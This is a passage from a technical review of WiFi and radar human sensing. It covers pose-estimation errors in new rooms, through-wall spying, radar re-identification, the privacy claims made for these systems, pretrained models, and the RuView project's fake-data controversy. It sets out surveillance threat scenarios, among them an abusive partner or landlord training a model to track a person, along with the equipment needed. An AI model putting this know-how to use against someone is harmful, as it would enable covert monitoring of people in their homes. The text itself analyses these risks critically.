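The table also gives an aligned error, calculated after moving, rotating and resizing the estimated skeleton to fit the true one as closely as possible. It measures the shape of the pose but not where the person is. All figures are in millimetres, and a dash means the paper gives no figure.

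| Model | Test data | Error, familiar rooms | Error, new room | Aligned error, familiar rooms | Aligned error, new room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline of Yang and colleagues | MM-Fi, everyday | 186.9 | 367.8 | 120.7 | 121.0 |
| *C-MambaPose* | MM-Fi, everyday | 165.1 | 298.5 | 100.8 | 102.2 |
| *C-MambaPose* | MM-Fi, rehabilitation | 194.8 | 317.6 | 99.8 | 101.1 |
| *RePos* | MM-Fi, everyday | – | 254.4 | – | 100.5 |
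| *RePos* | MM-Fi, rehabilitation | – | 284.1 | – | 99.3 |
| Yan and colleagues | Person-in-WiFi 3D, one to three people | 107.2 | 626.4 | 65.6 | – |
| Kim and colleagues | Person-in-WiFi 3D, one to three people | 93.5 | 324.2 | 65.1 | – |

### What the errors look like on a body

An error of 77 mm is about the width of a palm. If every joint were off by that much, a viewer could still tell whether an arm was raised, but not what the hand was doing. An error of 300 mm is roughly the distance from shoulder to elbow, and the 428 mm error in the classroom is about the width of a person's shoulders.

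Average errors this large mostly mean that the skeleton is in the wrong place. Suppose a model draws both arms hanging down when they are really straight up. If the arms are 60 cm long, each wrist is off by 1.2 m and each elbow by about 60 cm, but the average over 17 joints is only about 210 mm. For the average to reach 300 mm, the rest of the body must be off too, usually because the whole skeleton is a step away from the person.

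By the same arithmetic, an average error of about 100 mm can mean that one arm is completely wrong. The aligned error on MM-Fi stays near 100 mm in both familiar and new rooms. *C-MambaPose* takes this as a sign that the models still capture the shape of the pose in a new room. But the models may have learned little about the shape even in the familiar rooms, and mostly predicted a typical standing body everywhere. Over all 27 actions, the aligned error of Yang and colleagues' WiFi baseline was slightly lower in the new room (116.0 mm) than in the familiar ones (121.2 mm), which would be odd if the model were inferring much of the pose from the signal. Their radar model's aligned error did rise, from 57.3 mm in the familiar rooms to 73.7 mm in the new one.

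A baseline that always predicts the average pose would help settle this, but neither *C-MambaPose* nor *RePos* reports one. The doubt applies less to Person-in-WiFi 3D, where WiFi-JEPA's aligned error for one person in familiar rooms is 54.0 mm. The dataset's nine antenna links give a model more information than MM-Fi's three.

### Separating the pose from its position

*RePos* was designed to work in rooms it wasn't trained on. A model that learns joint coordinates directly also learns where people stood in the training rooms, which can distort its pose estimates. *RePos* therefore uses two networks. One estimates each joint's position relative to the pelvis and is trained without the person's location. The other estimates where the pelvis is, and the software adds the two results.

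In MM-Fi's fourth room, this reduced the error by 10 to 21% compared with earlier WiFi methods. Nearly all of the gain came from estimating the person's position more accurately. The error in the position of the pelvis fell by 15 to 23%, while the aligned error was only about 3 mm lower than that of the strongest earlier methods.

However, the second network did not find the person. On average, people in the fourth room stood 278 mm from where people had stood in the training rooms, in each room's own coordinates, but the network's estimates moved by only 13 mm, so it kept placing everyone near the old position. Its estimates were still closer than those of the other methods, and placing people there was fairly safe because everyone in MM-Fi stands in nearly the same place. It would fail in a home, where people walk around. The advantage also almost disappeared when the researchers trained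 the models further with one person's recordings from the new room. *RePos* then had an error of 242.9 mm, and the best earlier method had an error of 244.4 mm.

The first network locates the trunk more accurately than the limbs. Relative to the pelvis, its average error in the new room was 119.5 mm, but the wrists were off by about 330 mm, equivalent to rotating a straight 60 cm arm by about 32 degrees. Wrist and hand positions often reveal what someone is doing, so a skeleton can look plausible without showing the person's action correctly.

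Position can be hard to estimate even when the room doesn't change. In *Human Walking Sensing and Pose Estimation in the 6 GHz Band*, Yin, Brambilla and Nicoli (2026) adapted four WiFi pose models to other radio signals and tested them on one person walking in a 3 by 3 m area. After alignment, most models placed the joints within 6 to 10 cm of their true positions, but the unaligned skeletons in the paper's examples were about 50 cm from the person. The test was small, with only nine usable walks, and one person's steps look much alike.

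### Pose estimation through a wall

*CSIPose* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents through-wall pose estimation as an attack in which someone spies on a neighbour in the next room without access to the neighbour's network. In the experiments, a smartphone on the other side of a 20 cm concrete wall passively recorded CSI from ordinary WiFi traffic, and the software drew a 2D skeleton of 14 points.

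Sensing a person through a wall is harder than sensing one through a screen with several antennas, as some earlier systems did, because the wall blocks some of the waves that bounce off the person. The phone also had only one antenna, and the amount of WiFi traffic varied.

The volunteers performed eight set poses, one person at a time. In four, they raised and lowered an arm or a leg. In the other four, they stood still with an arm held out to the side or with their feet apart or together. Gu and colleagues counted a skeleton as correct if its points were on average within 50 pixels of those from a video. By this measure, 93.27% of the moving skeletons and 83.22% of the still ones were correct, but these figures come from the same two rooms as the training data.

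Accuracy was about the same in another pair of rooms with similar walls and dimensions. In a larger pair with a different layout, it fell to 55.36% for moving poses, or 32.75% with a stricter limit of 25 pixels. The person's position affected accuracy even more. For a waving arm, accuracy was around 90% at two positions in the training room and about 35% at two others.

For still poses, accuracy remained near 80% in the different rooms, but the measure is lenient because it averages the error over 14 points. If the software draws an arm hanging down when it is held out to the side, only the elbow and wrist are badly wrong. For a 60 cm arm, this adds about 9 cm to the average. Whether that exceeds 50 pixels depends on how large the person appears in the video.

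Gu and colleagues state that their system recognises patterns and cannot yet estimate arbitrary movements. A correct skeleton may therefore mean only that the system picked the right movement from the few it had already seen. Their scenario assumes that the neighbour's room resembles the attacker's. To collect training data, the attacker would need a camera, a person to film and two adjoining rooms with a similar wall between them. The model did work on new people. When trained on one volunteer and tested on ten, it was right under the stricter limit 77% of the time for a moving arm and 68% for a still one.

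### What an intruder would learn beyond presence

A stranger outside would learn little from these methods beyond the fact that someone is home. LeakyBeam can detect a person in a house it was never trained in, but the pose models have errors of 24 cm or more in new rooms, even when researchers placed the equipment around the person. The through-wall test used simpler equipment but covered only eight poses.

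An intruder may care less about exact joint positions than about whether someone is in bed, in the shower or on the floor after a fall. A person's head is far more than 30 cm lower when lying down than when standing, so a model might distinguish the two postures despite its errors. MM-Fi cannot be used to test this because its actions do not include lying or sitting.

Software can also classify the activity directly, without drawing a skeleton, but results in new rooms are mixed. In *Beyond Alignment* (2026), accuracy fell from over 89% in familiar rooms to 40.8% in a new one, even with a few labeled examples from that room. Zhang and colleagues saw accuracy fall by only a few percentage points, but they used recordings of each room while it was empty.

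The risk is greater from someone who had access to the room earlier, such as a landlord or an abusive partner. They could film themselves there for long enough to train a model, then remove the camera and leave the WiFi equipment. The model might then show roughly how a person moves around the room, until somebody rearranges the furniture or moves the router.

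## Sensing people with millimetre-wave radar

A radar sends its own signal and measures the echoes, so it does not depend on anyone's WiFi. It also measures distance directly, which WiFi does poorly. But a radar has to be placed facing the people it senses, with at most thin material in between, whereas a stranger can record BFI from the street with an ordinary laptop. Other equipment can also, in principle, detect a radar because it transmits.

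### Hardware and placement

The radars in recent studies are commercial products, and many are small modules built around a single chip. *Beyond Gait* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of recognising people from everyday movements, used a Texas Instruments module mounted 1.5 m above the floor. It covered 120 degrees and distances up to 7 m. According to Todt and colleagues, partly automated cars commonly use millimetre-wave radar. Google's second-generation Nest Hub, a bedside display, contains a small radar for tracking sleep.

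The software doesn't need a powerful computer. In *Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) ran pose estimation on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist computer with no separate graphics processor. *Why Learn What Physics Already Knows?* describes an even smaller design, with 5.1 million parameters. Its average joint error was 64 mm on a public dataset, compared with 52 to 55 mm for two camera-based models. A device like the Raspberry Pi could process all the radar data itself and send out only the estimated poses.

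Millimetre waves pass fairly well through cloth, thin plastic and plasterboard, but metal reflects them and thick concrete absorbs most of what enters it. A wall weakens a radar's signal twice, on the way out and on the way back. If a partition lets through a quarter of the power, a loss of 6 decibels (dB), the echo has a sixteenth of the power it would have without the partition. Doubling the distance would weaken the echo by the same amount, because echo power falls with the fourth power of distance. A radar that could just detect someone 8 m away in the open could therefore detect them only up to 4 m away through the partition.

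A one-way loss of L dB divides the range by 10^(L/20), so a wall with a loss of 30 dB would cut the same 8 m to about 25 cm. A radar hidden inside a plastic case is therefore a more realistic threat than one behind an outside wall. Radars built to detect people through walls generally use longer wavelengths, so results from them do not apply to these devices.

### From echoes to a body mesh

A radar's software first uses the Fourier transforms described earlier to sort the echoes into a grid by distance, speed and direction. Each cell holds the strength of the echo for one combination of these values. In M4Human, the dataset by Fan and colleagues, the grid covers the three dimensions of the room and has about 416,000 cells.

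The cells can be much finer in distance than in angle. The module that Wang, Han and colleagues used can separate reflectors 8.4 cm apart in distance, but only about 29 degrees apart in angle, which is 1.5 m at a range of 3 m. It can therefore separate an arm from a torso at the same distance only if they move at different speeds. Fan and colleagues used a more capable radar from Vayyar, with 20 antennas. Its 7 GHz bandwidth gives a distance resolution of about 2 cm.

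Zheng and colleagues put the share of grid cells without a person at 75 to 90%. Software usually reduces the grid to a point cloud. Many radar chips do this themselves, but with a threshold suited to detecting whole objects rather than limbs. The clouds can be very sparse, and the radars in Todt and colleagues' gait experiment produced only about 250 points a second.

A model then turns the grid or point cloud into an estimate of the person's body. Fan and colleagues' model, RT-Mesh, flattens the grid into a view from above, finds the person and crops the full grid around them. A second network uses the cropped grid to estimate the person's position, the rotation of each joint, ten numbers for body shape and the probability that the person is male or female. An existing computer model of the human body turns these values into a mesh, a surface of 10,475 connected points.

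Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Wave2Body*, divide the learning into three stages, so that only the last stage needs radar recordings labeled with the correct pose:

1. One network learns the structure of radar point clouds by filling in parts that the software has hidden.
2. Another learns what human poses look like from a large collection of motion-capture data, without any radar. It describes a pose with 24 tokens, each chosen from a list of 96 typical configurations of one body region.
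3. A translator learns to predict the body tokens from the radar data, while a separate network estimates where the pelvis is.

The body tokens help the model fill in limbs that the radar hardly detects. But a wrong pose still looks human, so a viewer may not notice the mistake.

### Accuracy on new people and movements

M4Human contains over 15 hours of recordings of 20 people performing 50 actions, including rehabilitation exercises, basketball and badminton. Fan and colleagues tested models on a random split, on four people who weren't in the training data, and on actions that weren't in it. The table gives the average joint error in millimetres, including errors in the person's location.

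| Model | Random split | New people | New actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RT-Mesh, radar grid | 77.2 | 120.2 | 122.0 |
| Gao and colleagues, radar point cloud | – | 102.5 | 115.3 |
| Colour camera | 87.0 | 128.4 | 110.6 |
| Depth camera | 72.1 | 115.5 | 106.9 |

RT-Mesh's average error for the full mesh was 90.9 mm on the random split, 135.1 mm with new people and 143.1 mm with new actions. On the random split, the mesh error was 72.4 mm when people exercised on the spot and 142.0 mm when they moved around the room.

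The colour camera estimated the joint rotations of new people much better than the radar did, with an average error of 9.3 degrees compared with 14.9 degrees for RT-Mesh. The radar seems to beat the camera on new people when errors in location are counted, because a single colour camera cannot measure distance directly. That comparison is misleading if the question is what the person is doing, since a radar may place the body more accurately and still get the posture wrong.

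Gao and colleagues also tested whether their model merely produced common poses, which remains a concern with some of the WiFi results. For new people, its predictions exactly matched the person's true body tokens in 22.6% of cases. They matched the tokens of another person performing the same action in 14.7% of cases, and those of the same person performing a different action in about 12%. The model had therefore learned something about the individual pose beyond what could be predicted from the action or the person alone. Its errors were largest at the wrists, elbows, ankles and feet.

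The error can depend more on the dataset than on the model. *Radar-Based 3D Human Pose Estimation* (Jung, Lim and Kong, 2026) reports an error of 36.7 mm on a dataset of people walking, recorded from two directions. On the paper's own dataset of varied indoor activities, the lowest error with the same general design was 128.2 mm. Both figures exclude errors in the person's location, so they are not directly comparable with those in the table.

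### Radar in a new room

M4Human does not include a test in a new room, meaning one absent from the training data. Chai, Zhu and Li (2026) report such a test in *HOMER*, using the MMVR dataset, with two radars and several people at a time. Their system's average precision was 25.3 out of 100 for drawing boxes around people and 16.1 for locating their joints. An earlier method scored 19.1 on the boxes with the same amount of radar data.

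Chai and colleagues' system scored 25.1 on the whole test set, almost the same as in the new room. The change of room may not be the main difficulty, unless that room makes up most of the test set. But the scores are low, and it remains hard to find several people and estimate their poses, even with two radars.

Part of the processing transfers well between rooms. Zheng and colleagues set a filter for stationary objects in one room, then used it in others without adjustment. It removed more than 97% of the energy from stationary objects, because a wall or a table has zero speed in any room. WiFi models have no comparably simple way to separate a person from the room.

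A new room can also change where people stand and which way they face. *DGHMesh* (Guo and Chen, 2026) provides a public dataset for testing changes of position, orientation and person separately. This should make it easier to find out why a model fails in somebody's home.

### Presence, posture and breathing

Detecting a moving person is the easiest task for a radar, because it can use speed to distinguish the person from the furniture. In Wang, Han and colleagues' recordings, the radar tracked a seated person for an average of 31 frames, or 1.7 seconds, partly because the filter that removes stationary objects also removes people who sit still.

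Radar can detect a person who keeps still by their breathing, but this requires different processing. A chest that moves 5 mm in two seconds has an average speed of 0.25 cm/s. The pose-estimation radar, as configured, could distinguish only speeds at least 9.3 cm/s apart, so it would group the chest with stationary objects. The movement still shifts the phase of a 60 GHz echo by two full cycles, so software can detect it by keeping the stationary echoes and tracking their phase for several seconds. A radar set up to estimate poses may therefore miss a sleeping person whom the same hardware could detect with other software.

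Posture is easier to recognise than identity. Wang, Han and colleagues trained a network to distinguish sitting, lying, standing and walking, and the movements between them. They left each of their 11 participants out of the training in turn and tested the network on that person. It correctly classified 95.7% of clips, each about a second long. The participants followed set routines in one conference room, so the test doesn't show how well the network would work in a bedroom. The routines also didn't include falls. Still, this test is better evidence of what an intruder could learn about someone's activities than any of the WiFi pose tests in new rooms.

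Finer distinctions are harder. Todt and colleagues tried to use radar to tell apart normal walking, hurrying, carrying a backpack and carrying a crate. Accuracy on new people was 31 to 65%, depending on the radar's position, compared with 25% for guessing. They used an existing network for identifying people and had not tuned it for this task.

### Recognising people by radar

Radar can recognise people from a fixed group if the training and test recordings come from the same visit. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests on *MMGait*, a dataset of 725 people walking past cameras, a lidar and a radar. They trained their networks on 200 people and tested them on the other 525, so the test measures re-identification of people who were not in the training data.

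| Study | People tested | Time covered | Best accuracy | Strangers included? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Todt and colleagues | 199, of whom 64 returned | Three sessions in about four months | 83.4% in the same session, 9.1% in another | No |
| Wang, Cai and colleagues | 525 | One month for the whole group | 39.5% normally, 28.3% in other clothes | No |
| Wang, Han and colleagues | 11 | Several days | 68.0% from everyday movements | No |
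| *mmFHE* | 12 | One session for the higher figure | 99.9% with the same hand gestures, 78.6% with different ones | No |

The 83.4% figure in Todt and colleagues' test comes from a radar at hip height beside the walking path. The same system was right in only 18.9% and 31.4% of cases at two other positions, though these two figures may be too low because the researchers had tuned its settings only for the first position. At the first position, another system's accuracy fell from 81.0% among ten people to 73.4% among 20 and 23.3% among all 199.

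Todt and colleagues tested the systems on another session and concluded that radar did not clearly exceed chance. But their best radar accuracy, 9.1%, is about 18 times the 0.5% expected from guessing among 199 people, so the radar data probably contained some lasting trace of the person. That accuracy is still far too low to identify anyone reliably. Lidar recordings of the same walks gave 78%, which suggests that the main problem was the sparse radar data or the software rather than a change in how people walked.

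In *MMGait*, the network compared each walk with one stored walk per person from another viewing direction. It identified the right person from radar data 39.5% of the time, which is high for such sparse data and far above the 0.2% expected from guessing, though lidar reached 97.0%. The recordings were made over a month, but each participant may not have returned on a different day. When given a person's outline from ordinary video, the network picked the right radar recording in only 3.6% of cases. An observer who has only a video of the target would therefore gain little from a radar without first recording the target with one.

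A home contains fewer people but offers many more chances to record them. Wang, Han and colleagues recorded people lying down, sitting and getting up, because few homes have room for a long walk. Their network identified people best from the movement from sitting to lying, with 80.8% accuracy if the type of movement was supplied in advance. Accuracy for standing and walking was only 62.5%. The participants changed their outer clothing over several days, but the researchers did not separate the training and test data by day, so the network may have been trained on recordings from the same day as the test.

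They also tested the network on people it had not trained on and report that it found the right person in 82.1% of cases. But each test involved only two people, so guessing would be right about half the time. They call this test "open-set", but the system had stored recordings of both people and never had to reject anyone.

The gesture result in *mmFHE* shows that identification doesn't require walking. A fairly simple classifier trained on three hand gestures recognised 12 people from two other gestures with 78.6% accuracy. It used the raw radar signal, which contains much information that a point cloud leaves out.

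None of the four studies measured the false match rate, so readers cannot tell from the accuracy figures how often a radar in a hallway would mistake a visitor for a resident.

### Early pretrained radar models

Labeled radar recordings are expensive, and models improve when trained on more of them. When Fan and colleagues increased the number of people in the training data from 4 to 16, RT-Mesh's mesh error on new people fell from 161.0 to 135.1 mm. Pretraining can use the much larger supply of unlabeled recordings.

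*Towards Building a Foundation Model for Wireless Sensing* presents a pilot model trained on unlabeled data from one small Infineon radar. In tests of presence detection, it was competitive with existing pretrained models, including one made for images. *PT³* (2026) uses point clouds of people from several datasets, devices and frequency bands. Its model describes a person's state as a mixture of a few shared patterns and learns to predict how the mixture will change. A model that works across devices would be more useful to care companies, and also to anyone whose radar differs from the developers'.

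*Teaching Foundation Models to Read mmWave* (2026) connects radar to a language model, so that a user can ask a series of questions about a person's behaviour. The system learns from correct 3D poses during training but needs only the radar afterwards. Carers could use it without interpreting skeletons themselves, and so could someone spying on a partner.

Gao and colleagues have published their code, and Wang, Cai and colleagues have published code and trained gait models. The language system's code and dataset are promised for when its paper is published.

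### Whether radar poses protect privacy

Researchers often present radar as the private option for bedrooms and bathrooms. Zheng and colleagues write that it captures no identifiable images, "eliminating the privacy concerns inherent to cameras". Wang, Han and colleagues, whose paper aims to identify people, say that radar preserves privacy because it leaves out faces and detailed appearance.

The lack of an image is a benefit, but a pose can still identify someone. In *MMGait*, Wang, Cai and colleagues also tested skeletons that software had extracted from ordinary video. They identified the right person among 525 in 84.7% of cases using two-dimensional skeletons, and in 42.8% using three-dimensional ones. None of the identification studies above used skeletons estimated from radar, which are less accurate and may make people harder to identify. Any protection from this inaccuracy will weaken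 as the models improve.

A mesh contains more information than a skeleton. RT-Mesh, for example, estimates body shape and sex as part of its normal output. Radar skeletons can also reveal what someone is doing. Fan and colleagues used software to classify them into 50 actions. On the random split, it was right 64.8% of the time, almost the same as the 65.7% it achieved with skeletons from motion capture. With people who were not in the training data, its accuracy on radar skeletons was 59.9%.

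Todt and colleagues argue that these sensors should face the same public scrutiny as video cameras, and that the law should treat their recordings as biometric data. Their results support this more strongly for lidar and depth cameras than for radar, which was of little use for recognising people months later. Radar in a home warrants scrutiny more for what it reveals about people's behaviour than for its ability to identify them. Someone who steals the recordings from a bathroom sensor usually knows whose bathroom it is, and could learn when that person got up at night, how long they stayed and whether they had trouble standing.

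## What openly released models do in a new room

Someone who downloads a sensing model will usually run it in a room that its developers never recorded. Pretraining on recordings from many other rooms has raised accuracy in new rooms by up to 16 percentage points in published tests, but accuracy there usually remains well below that in familiar rooms. The popular open project RuView has published a pose model that places 82.69% of joints correctly when tested on a random split of the data, and 10.6% in a new room.

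### What "open" can cover

An "open" project may have published a paper, a dataset, code, weights, firmware or a working product. A paper explains the method, but readers have to rebuild the system themselves. With the code and a dataset, they can train their own model. With the weights, they can skip the training, but their signals must be in the model's input format. Many WiFi chips need special firmware to supply those signals. A working product combines all of these, so its users don't have to program anything.

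Three recent papers present large pretrained models for WiFi sensing, but none announces a release of the model's weights. Eckhoff and colleagues, at a Huawei research laboratory, used only public datasets and listed their main training settings. Pretraining took 14.75 hours on a single graphics processor, so a university laboratory could repeat it. *AM-FM* would be much harder to rebuild, because Zhu and colleagues trained it on about 20 terabytes of recordings from people's homes, obtained with help from companies that make router chips. An outsider would need similar partners and volunteers.

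RuView has published code, sensor firmware and several sets of weights. The code is free for any use, but its best pose model was trained on the MM-Fi dataset, whose licence forbids commercial use. The model carries the same restriction, so a company may not sell a fall alarm built on it.

### Why a new room changes the signal

Domain shift happens because the receiver measures the sum of all the signal's paths, and most of those paths depend on the room. In the earlier example, the steady signal has strength 1 and the reflection from the chest has strength 0.1. If breathing out moves the reflection from 60 to 120 degrees out of step with the steady signal, the total strength falls from about 1.05 to 0.95. In another room, the walls and furniture may shift the steady signal by half a cycle. The same breath then raises the total from about 0.95 to 1.05, and a model that links a weaker signal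 to breathing out mistakes it for breathing in.

Jiang and colleagues review several ways to make models less dependent on the room. Software can convert the signal into the speeds of body parts relative to the person, but this often requires several receivers in known positions. Developers can randomly distort the training recordings to add variety, though too much distortion hides the movement. They can also train the model against a second network that predicts which room a recording came from. The model learns to remove the clues that the second network uses, but it may also remove useful information.

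Pretraining uses unlabeled recordings. Jiang and colleagues hid 80% of each recording and trained a network to fill in the hidden part. To do this well, the network has to learn how WiFi signals typically vary over time and between frequencies. If some of those patterns are the same everywhere, the network has less to learn when it is later trained with labels. But pretraining doesn't separate the person's effect on the signal from the room's, since knowing the room also helps the network fill in the gaps.

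### Results with public datasets

Jiang and colleagues, at the University of New South Wales, pretrained their models on 1.3 million samples from 14 public datasets, recorded with four types of device. The samples are less varied than their number suggests. The researchers cut recordings into overlapping two-second clips and counted each transmitting antenna, each receiver and each 20 MHz slice of a wider channel separately, so one moment in one room could supply many samples. One dataset, XRF55, accounts for 38% of the total.

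They then trained each model on labeled recordings for a particular task and tested it on people or rooms not in its training data. They call these tests "zero-shot", meaning only that the model had no data from the new room or person; it still needed labeled examples of the same task from elsewhere. In the main tests, accuracy was 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points higher than for the same network without pretraining.

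Eckhoff and colleagues collected 25 public datasets and pretrained a model called UniCSI on 426 hours of recordings from some of them. They wanted to solve a problem of format. An old network card may report 30 subcarriers and a newer one 2,048, but most networks expect a fixed number, so developers either fill the gaps with zeros or convert every recording to the same size. UniCSI instead gives the network each subcarrier's relative position in the channel. For subcarrier k out of K, counting from zero, the position is

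(2k − K + 1) / K,

which runs from nearly −1 at one edge of the channel to nearly 1 at the other. The same network can then accept any number of subcarriers.

The table shows both studies' results in new rooms. Jiang and colleagues measured accuracy. Eckhoff and colleagues used macro-F1, a score that counts both missed and false detections and gives every activity equal weight.

| Study | Task and dataset | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
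| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jiang and colleagues | Activities, WiMANS | 37.7% | 47.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 55 activities, XRF55 | 6.8% | 19.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Nine gestures, Widar 3.0 | 33.5% | 41.2% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Identifying 11 people, GaitID | 50.4% | 66.1% |
| Eckhoff and colleagues | Activities, WiMANS (5 GHz only) | 55.7% | 55.8% |
| Eckhoff and colleagues | 55 activities, XRF55 | 39.5% | 39.8% |
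| Eckhoff and colleagues | Eight activities, SHARP | 58.5% | 71.1% |
| Eckhoff and colleagues | 12 activities, Exposing the CSI | 47.6% | 45.2% |

Pretraining clearly helped UniCSI in only one of its four new-room tests. On XRF55, UniCSI without any pretraining scored about twice as high as Jiang and colleagues' pretrained model. The two scores are not strictly comparable, partly because UniCSI combined predictions from several antenna links. Still, some of the gains Jiang and colleagues found may come from comparing against a weak network.

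A network's design can matter more than pretraining. On the Exposing the CSI dataset, a pretrained network that filled missing subcarriers with zeros scored 7.6%, and UniCSI scored 45.2%. On SHARP, however, the zero-filling network scored 75.7% and beat UniCSI.

UniCSI's pretraining helped most when labels were scarce. With five labeled samples of each activity, it raised the average macro-F1 from 17.3% to 43.7%. That average covers eight tests, some of which used random splits, so it doesn't only measure performance in new rooms.

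### Identification in a new room

In Jiang and colleagues' new-room tests, identification gained the most from pretraining. The pretrained model chose the right person out of 11 in 66.1% of cases, compared with 9% for guessing. By contrast, the networks in *XGait* did little better than guessing in a new location.

Most of the difference can't come from pretraining, because the same network was right 50.4% of the time without it. The GaitID dataset may be easier, since people walked along four set tracks and six receivers recorded them. The model also had labeled recordings of the same 11 people from other rooms, and the test included no strangers.

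### How much more data would help

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, each tenfold increase in pretraining data raised accuracy by about the same number of points. A model pretrained on about 1,300 samples did worse than one with no pretraining. Pretraining on about 13,000 samples made little difference, and accuracy was still rising at 1.3 million.

For gestures in a new room, accuracy therefore rose from about 33.5% to 41.2% while the data grew a hundredfold, or about 3.9 points for every factor of ten. If N is the number of samples in millions, the trend is roughly

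accuracy = 41.2 + 3.9 log₁₀(N / 1.3).

If the trend continued, a hundred times more data would bring accuracy to about 49%, and reaching 90% would take trillions of times more. More recordings of the same kind therefore can't solve the problem alone. More varied data or better measurements might change the trend.

Increasing the size of the model from 15 million to 86 million parameters improved accuracy in new rooms by only 0.9 points. The researchers conclude that the shortage of varied data, rather than the size of the model, limits performance.

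In one experiment, the researchers left the whole gesture dataset out of pretraining. This most resembles the situation of someone who downloads a pretrained model and uses it with their own equipment. Accuracy in the new room was 38.6%, so about two-thirds of the gain remained. But they still trained the model on labeled gestures from other rooms, recorded with the same equipment as the test. Someone with a new device would have to make similar recordings themselves.

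### A much larger private dataset

*AM-FM*, published in February 2026, used a larger and more realistic set of recordings. Zhu and colleagues recorded 20 types of commercial device in 11 homes, day and night, while 26 people aged 5 to 65 went about their lives. The 439 days of recordings produced 9.2 million samples.

With labeled data for each task, the pretrained model scored an AUC of 0.989 at detecting whether a home was occupied. The same network without pretraining scored 0.566, but its answers were so unbalanced that it must have predicted "empty" almost every time. Its training had probably failed, so the gap is weak evidence of how much pretraining usually helps.

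The pretrained model was 79.6% accurate at estimating a person's distance from a device, but the paper doesn't state whether the test homes were also in the training data. Models in the earlier *CSI-Bench* study, whose dataset this test uses, were 86% accurate in familiar homes and 30% in a new one. The 79.6% is therefore a major advance if the test homes were new to the model, but below the earlier result if they were familiar.

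Pretraining did not help identify people when labels were plentiful. With or without it, the model identified the right person out of six about 94% of the time. But with only 50 labeled samples per person, pretraining raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.86. A model like this could therefore make it easier to recognise residents from short recordings, if those recordings were labeled with names.

### The effect of receiver hardware

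A model can fail on a new device even if the room stays the same. Jiang and colleagues pretrained a model on 5 GHz recordings, then trained and tested it on activities recorded at 2.4 GHz, the band used by the cheap ESP32 boards in many hobby projects. Pretraining raised accuracy on new people from 17.8% to 40.2%, but in a new room only from 17.4% to 17.7%.

Results were better on another brand of hardware. Jiang and colleagues left all recordings from one TP-Link router out of pretraining, then trained and tested the model on data from that router. Pretraining improved activity recognition from 92.6% to 95.6% and identification from 78.3% to 86.1%. The dataset has no separate test for new rooms, so these figures show only that pretraining can help with a new device.

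All three pretrained models use the strength of each subcarrier and ignore its phase. Ignoring phase makes it easier to combine recordings from different devices, because phase errors vary from chip to chip and some public datasets omit phase. But it also discards information about a signal's direction.

Before collecting data, Zhu and colleagues also excluded devices that had unstable timing, seemed to detect movement in an empty room or barely responded to a person. This makes sense for a commercial service that can choose its hardware, but an eavesdropper may have to work with whatever devices a household owns.

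### RuView and the accusations against it

RuView, a project on the code-sharing site GitHub, claims to turn cheap WiFi boards into a system that can detect people, measure their breathing and heart rate, and estimate their pose through walls. Trendshift's *ruvnet/wifi-densepose* recorded 5,500 stars, which are GitHub's bookmarks, when the project was eight months old and had an earlier name. Gadgetbyte Nepal's *RuView claims to turn your WiFi router into a through-wall camera* put the number at about 45,000 around the start of April 2026, and it later passed 60,000. Stars measure interest, and many people who gave them may never have connected a sensor.

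RuView's README, the page that introduces the project, suggests uses ranging from care homes to military teams searching buildings. It states that the system can use signals from neighbours' routers. It also states that one of the system's methods "ensures the model works in any room", but the project's own tests contradict this.

In early 2026, a critic called Deletexiumu described the RuView project as a scam. CNX Software's *RuView project leverages ESP32 nodes for WiFi-based presence detection, pose estimation* (2026) reports that, at the time, the code filled several variables with random numbers and the project lacked trained weights, a dataset and code for evaluating its accuracy.

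The developer's records confirm much of this. WiFi-DensePose's *ADR-011* (2026), a design document from February that uses the project's earlier name, lists places where the software produced made-up data. One function returned random numbers as the Doppler shift, and another did so when it couldn't read the sensor. The software could also generate fake poses and occupancy statistics. According to the document, anyone who started the system in its default configuration without suitable hardware got plausible but entirely fake results.

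A user could have mistaken invented people for real ones, so the document understates the problem by calling it "a perception problem with technical root causes". The developer proposed replacing the random values with real calculations or error messages, and adding a test that anyone could run. The test checks that the output from a fixed recording matches a published fingerprint. This can show that the software gives the same answer each time, but not that the answer is correct.

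The problem extended beyond the early code. RuView's *Release v1609* states that the server had also been switching to simulated data when it found no sensor. The only sign was a line in a log file, and programs that received the data could not distinguish it from real data. The server now stops with an error in that case unless the user explicitly asks for a simulation.

King of Computer Media's *Can You Use Wi-Fi to See Through Walls* (2026) went further, repeating claims from a blog and a Reddit discussion that the whole system was a fraud and its display a recorded animation. It also said the developers had not publicly answered the accusations, although the February document had already acknowledged much of the fake data. CNX Software checked one of the disputed files in March and found that the random values were gone. It concluded that some of the claims were probably exaggerated,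 but nothing suggested the project was completely useless.

In *Marketing vs Reality*, a more measured critic, lanceharvie, called RuView a legitimate research project with misleading marketing. The user must install dedicated sensors around the building, load special software onto them and recalibrate them when furniture moves, so "ordinary WiFi" is not enough. The critic considered presence detection and vital-sign measurement the more mature features, but did not test them.

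### RuView's pose models

RuView has several pose models, and its best score doesn't come from the cheap sensors it promotes. The model card for *wifi-densepose-mmfi-pose*, which anyone can download, gives results on the MM-Fi dataset. The README gives a separate result for a model that runs with a single ESP32 board.

| Model and test | PCK@20 |
| --- | --- |
| MM-Fi model, random split | 82.69% |
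| MM-Fi model, new people | 63.7% |
| MM-Fi model, new room | 10.6% |
| MM-Fi model, new room, after domain alignment | 17.5% |
| MM-Fi model, new room, after 5 labeled samples per person | 60% |
| MM-Fi model, new room, after 200 labeled samples per person | 73.1% |
| Live model for one ESP32 board | 3.0% |

The developer deserves some credit for lowering the random-split score from 91.86% to 82.69% after switching to the stricter definition of PCK@20 used in an earlier study. The developer also warns in the card that this score does not show how well the model works in real buildings.

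The 64% result comes from a test on new people in rooms that were in the training data, although the card elsewhere describes it as applying to "a new person in a new room". The result for a new room is 10.6%. Domain alignment, which adjusts the model so that signals from different rooms have similar overall statistics, raised it only to 17.5%.

Calibration seems to solve most of the problem. Five labeled samples per person, or half a second of data, raised accuracy from 10.6% to 60%. According to the card, with a little calibration "there is no unsolved deployment case".

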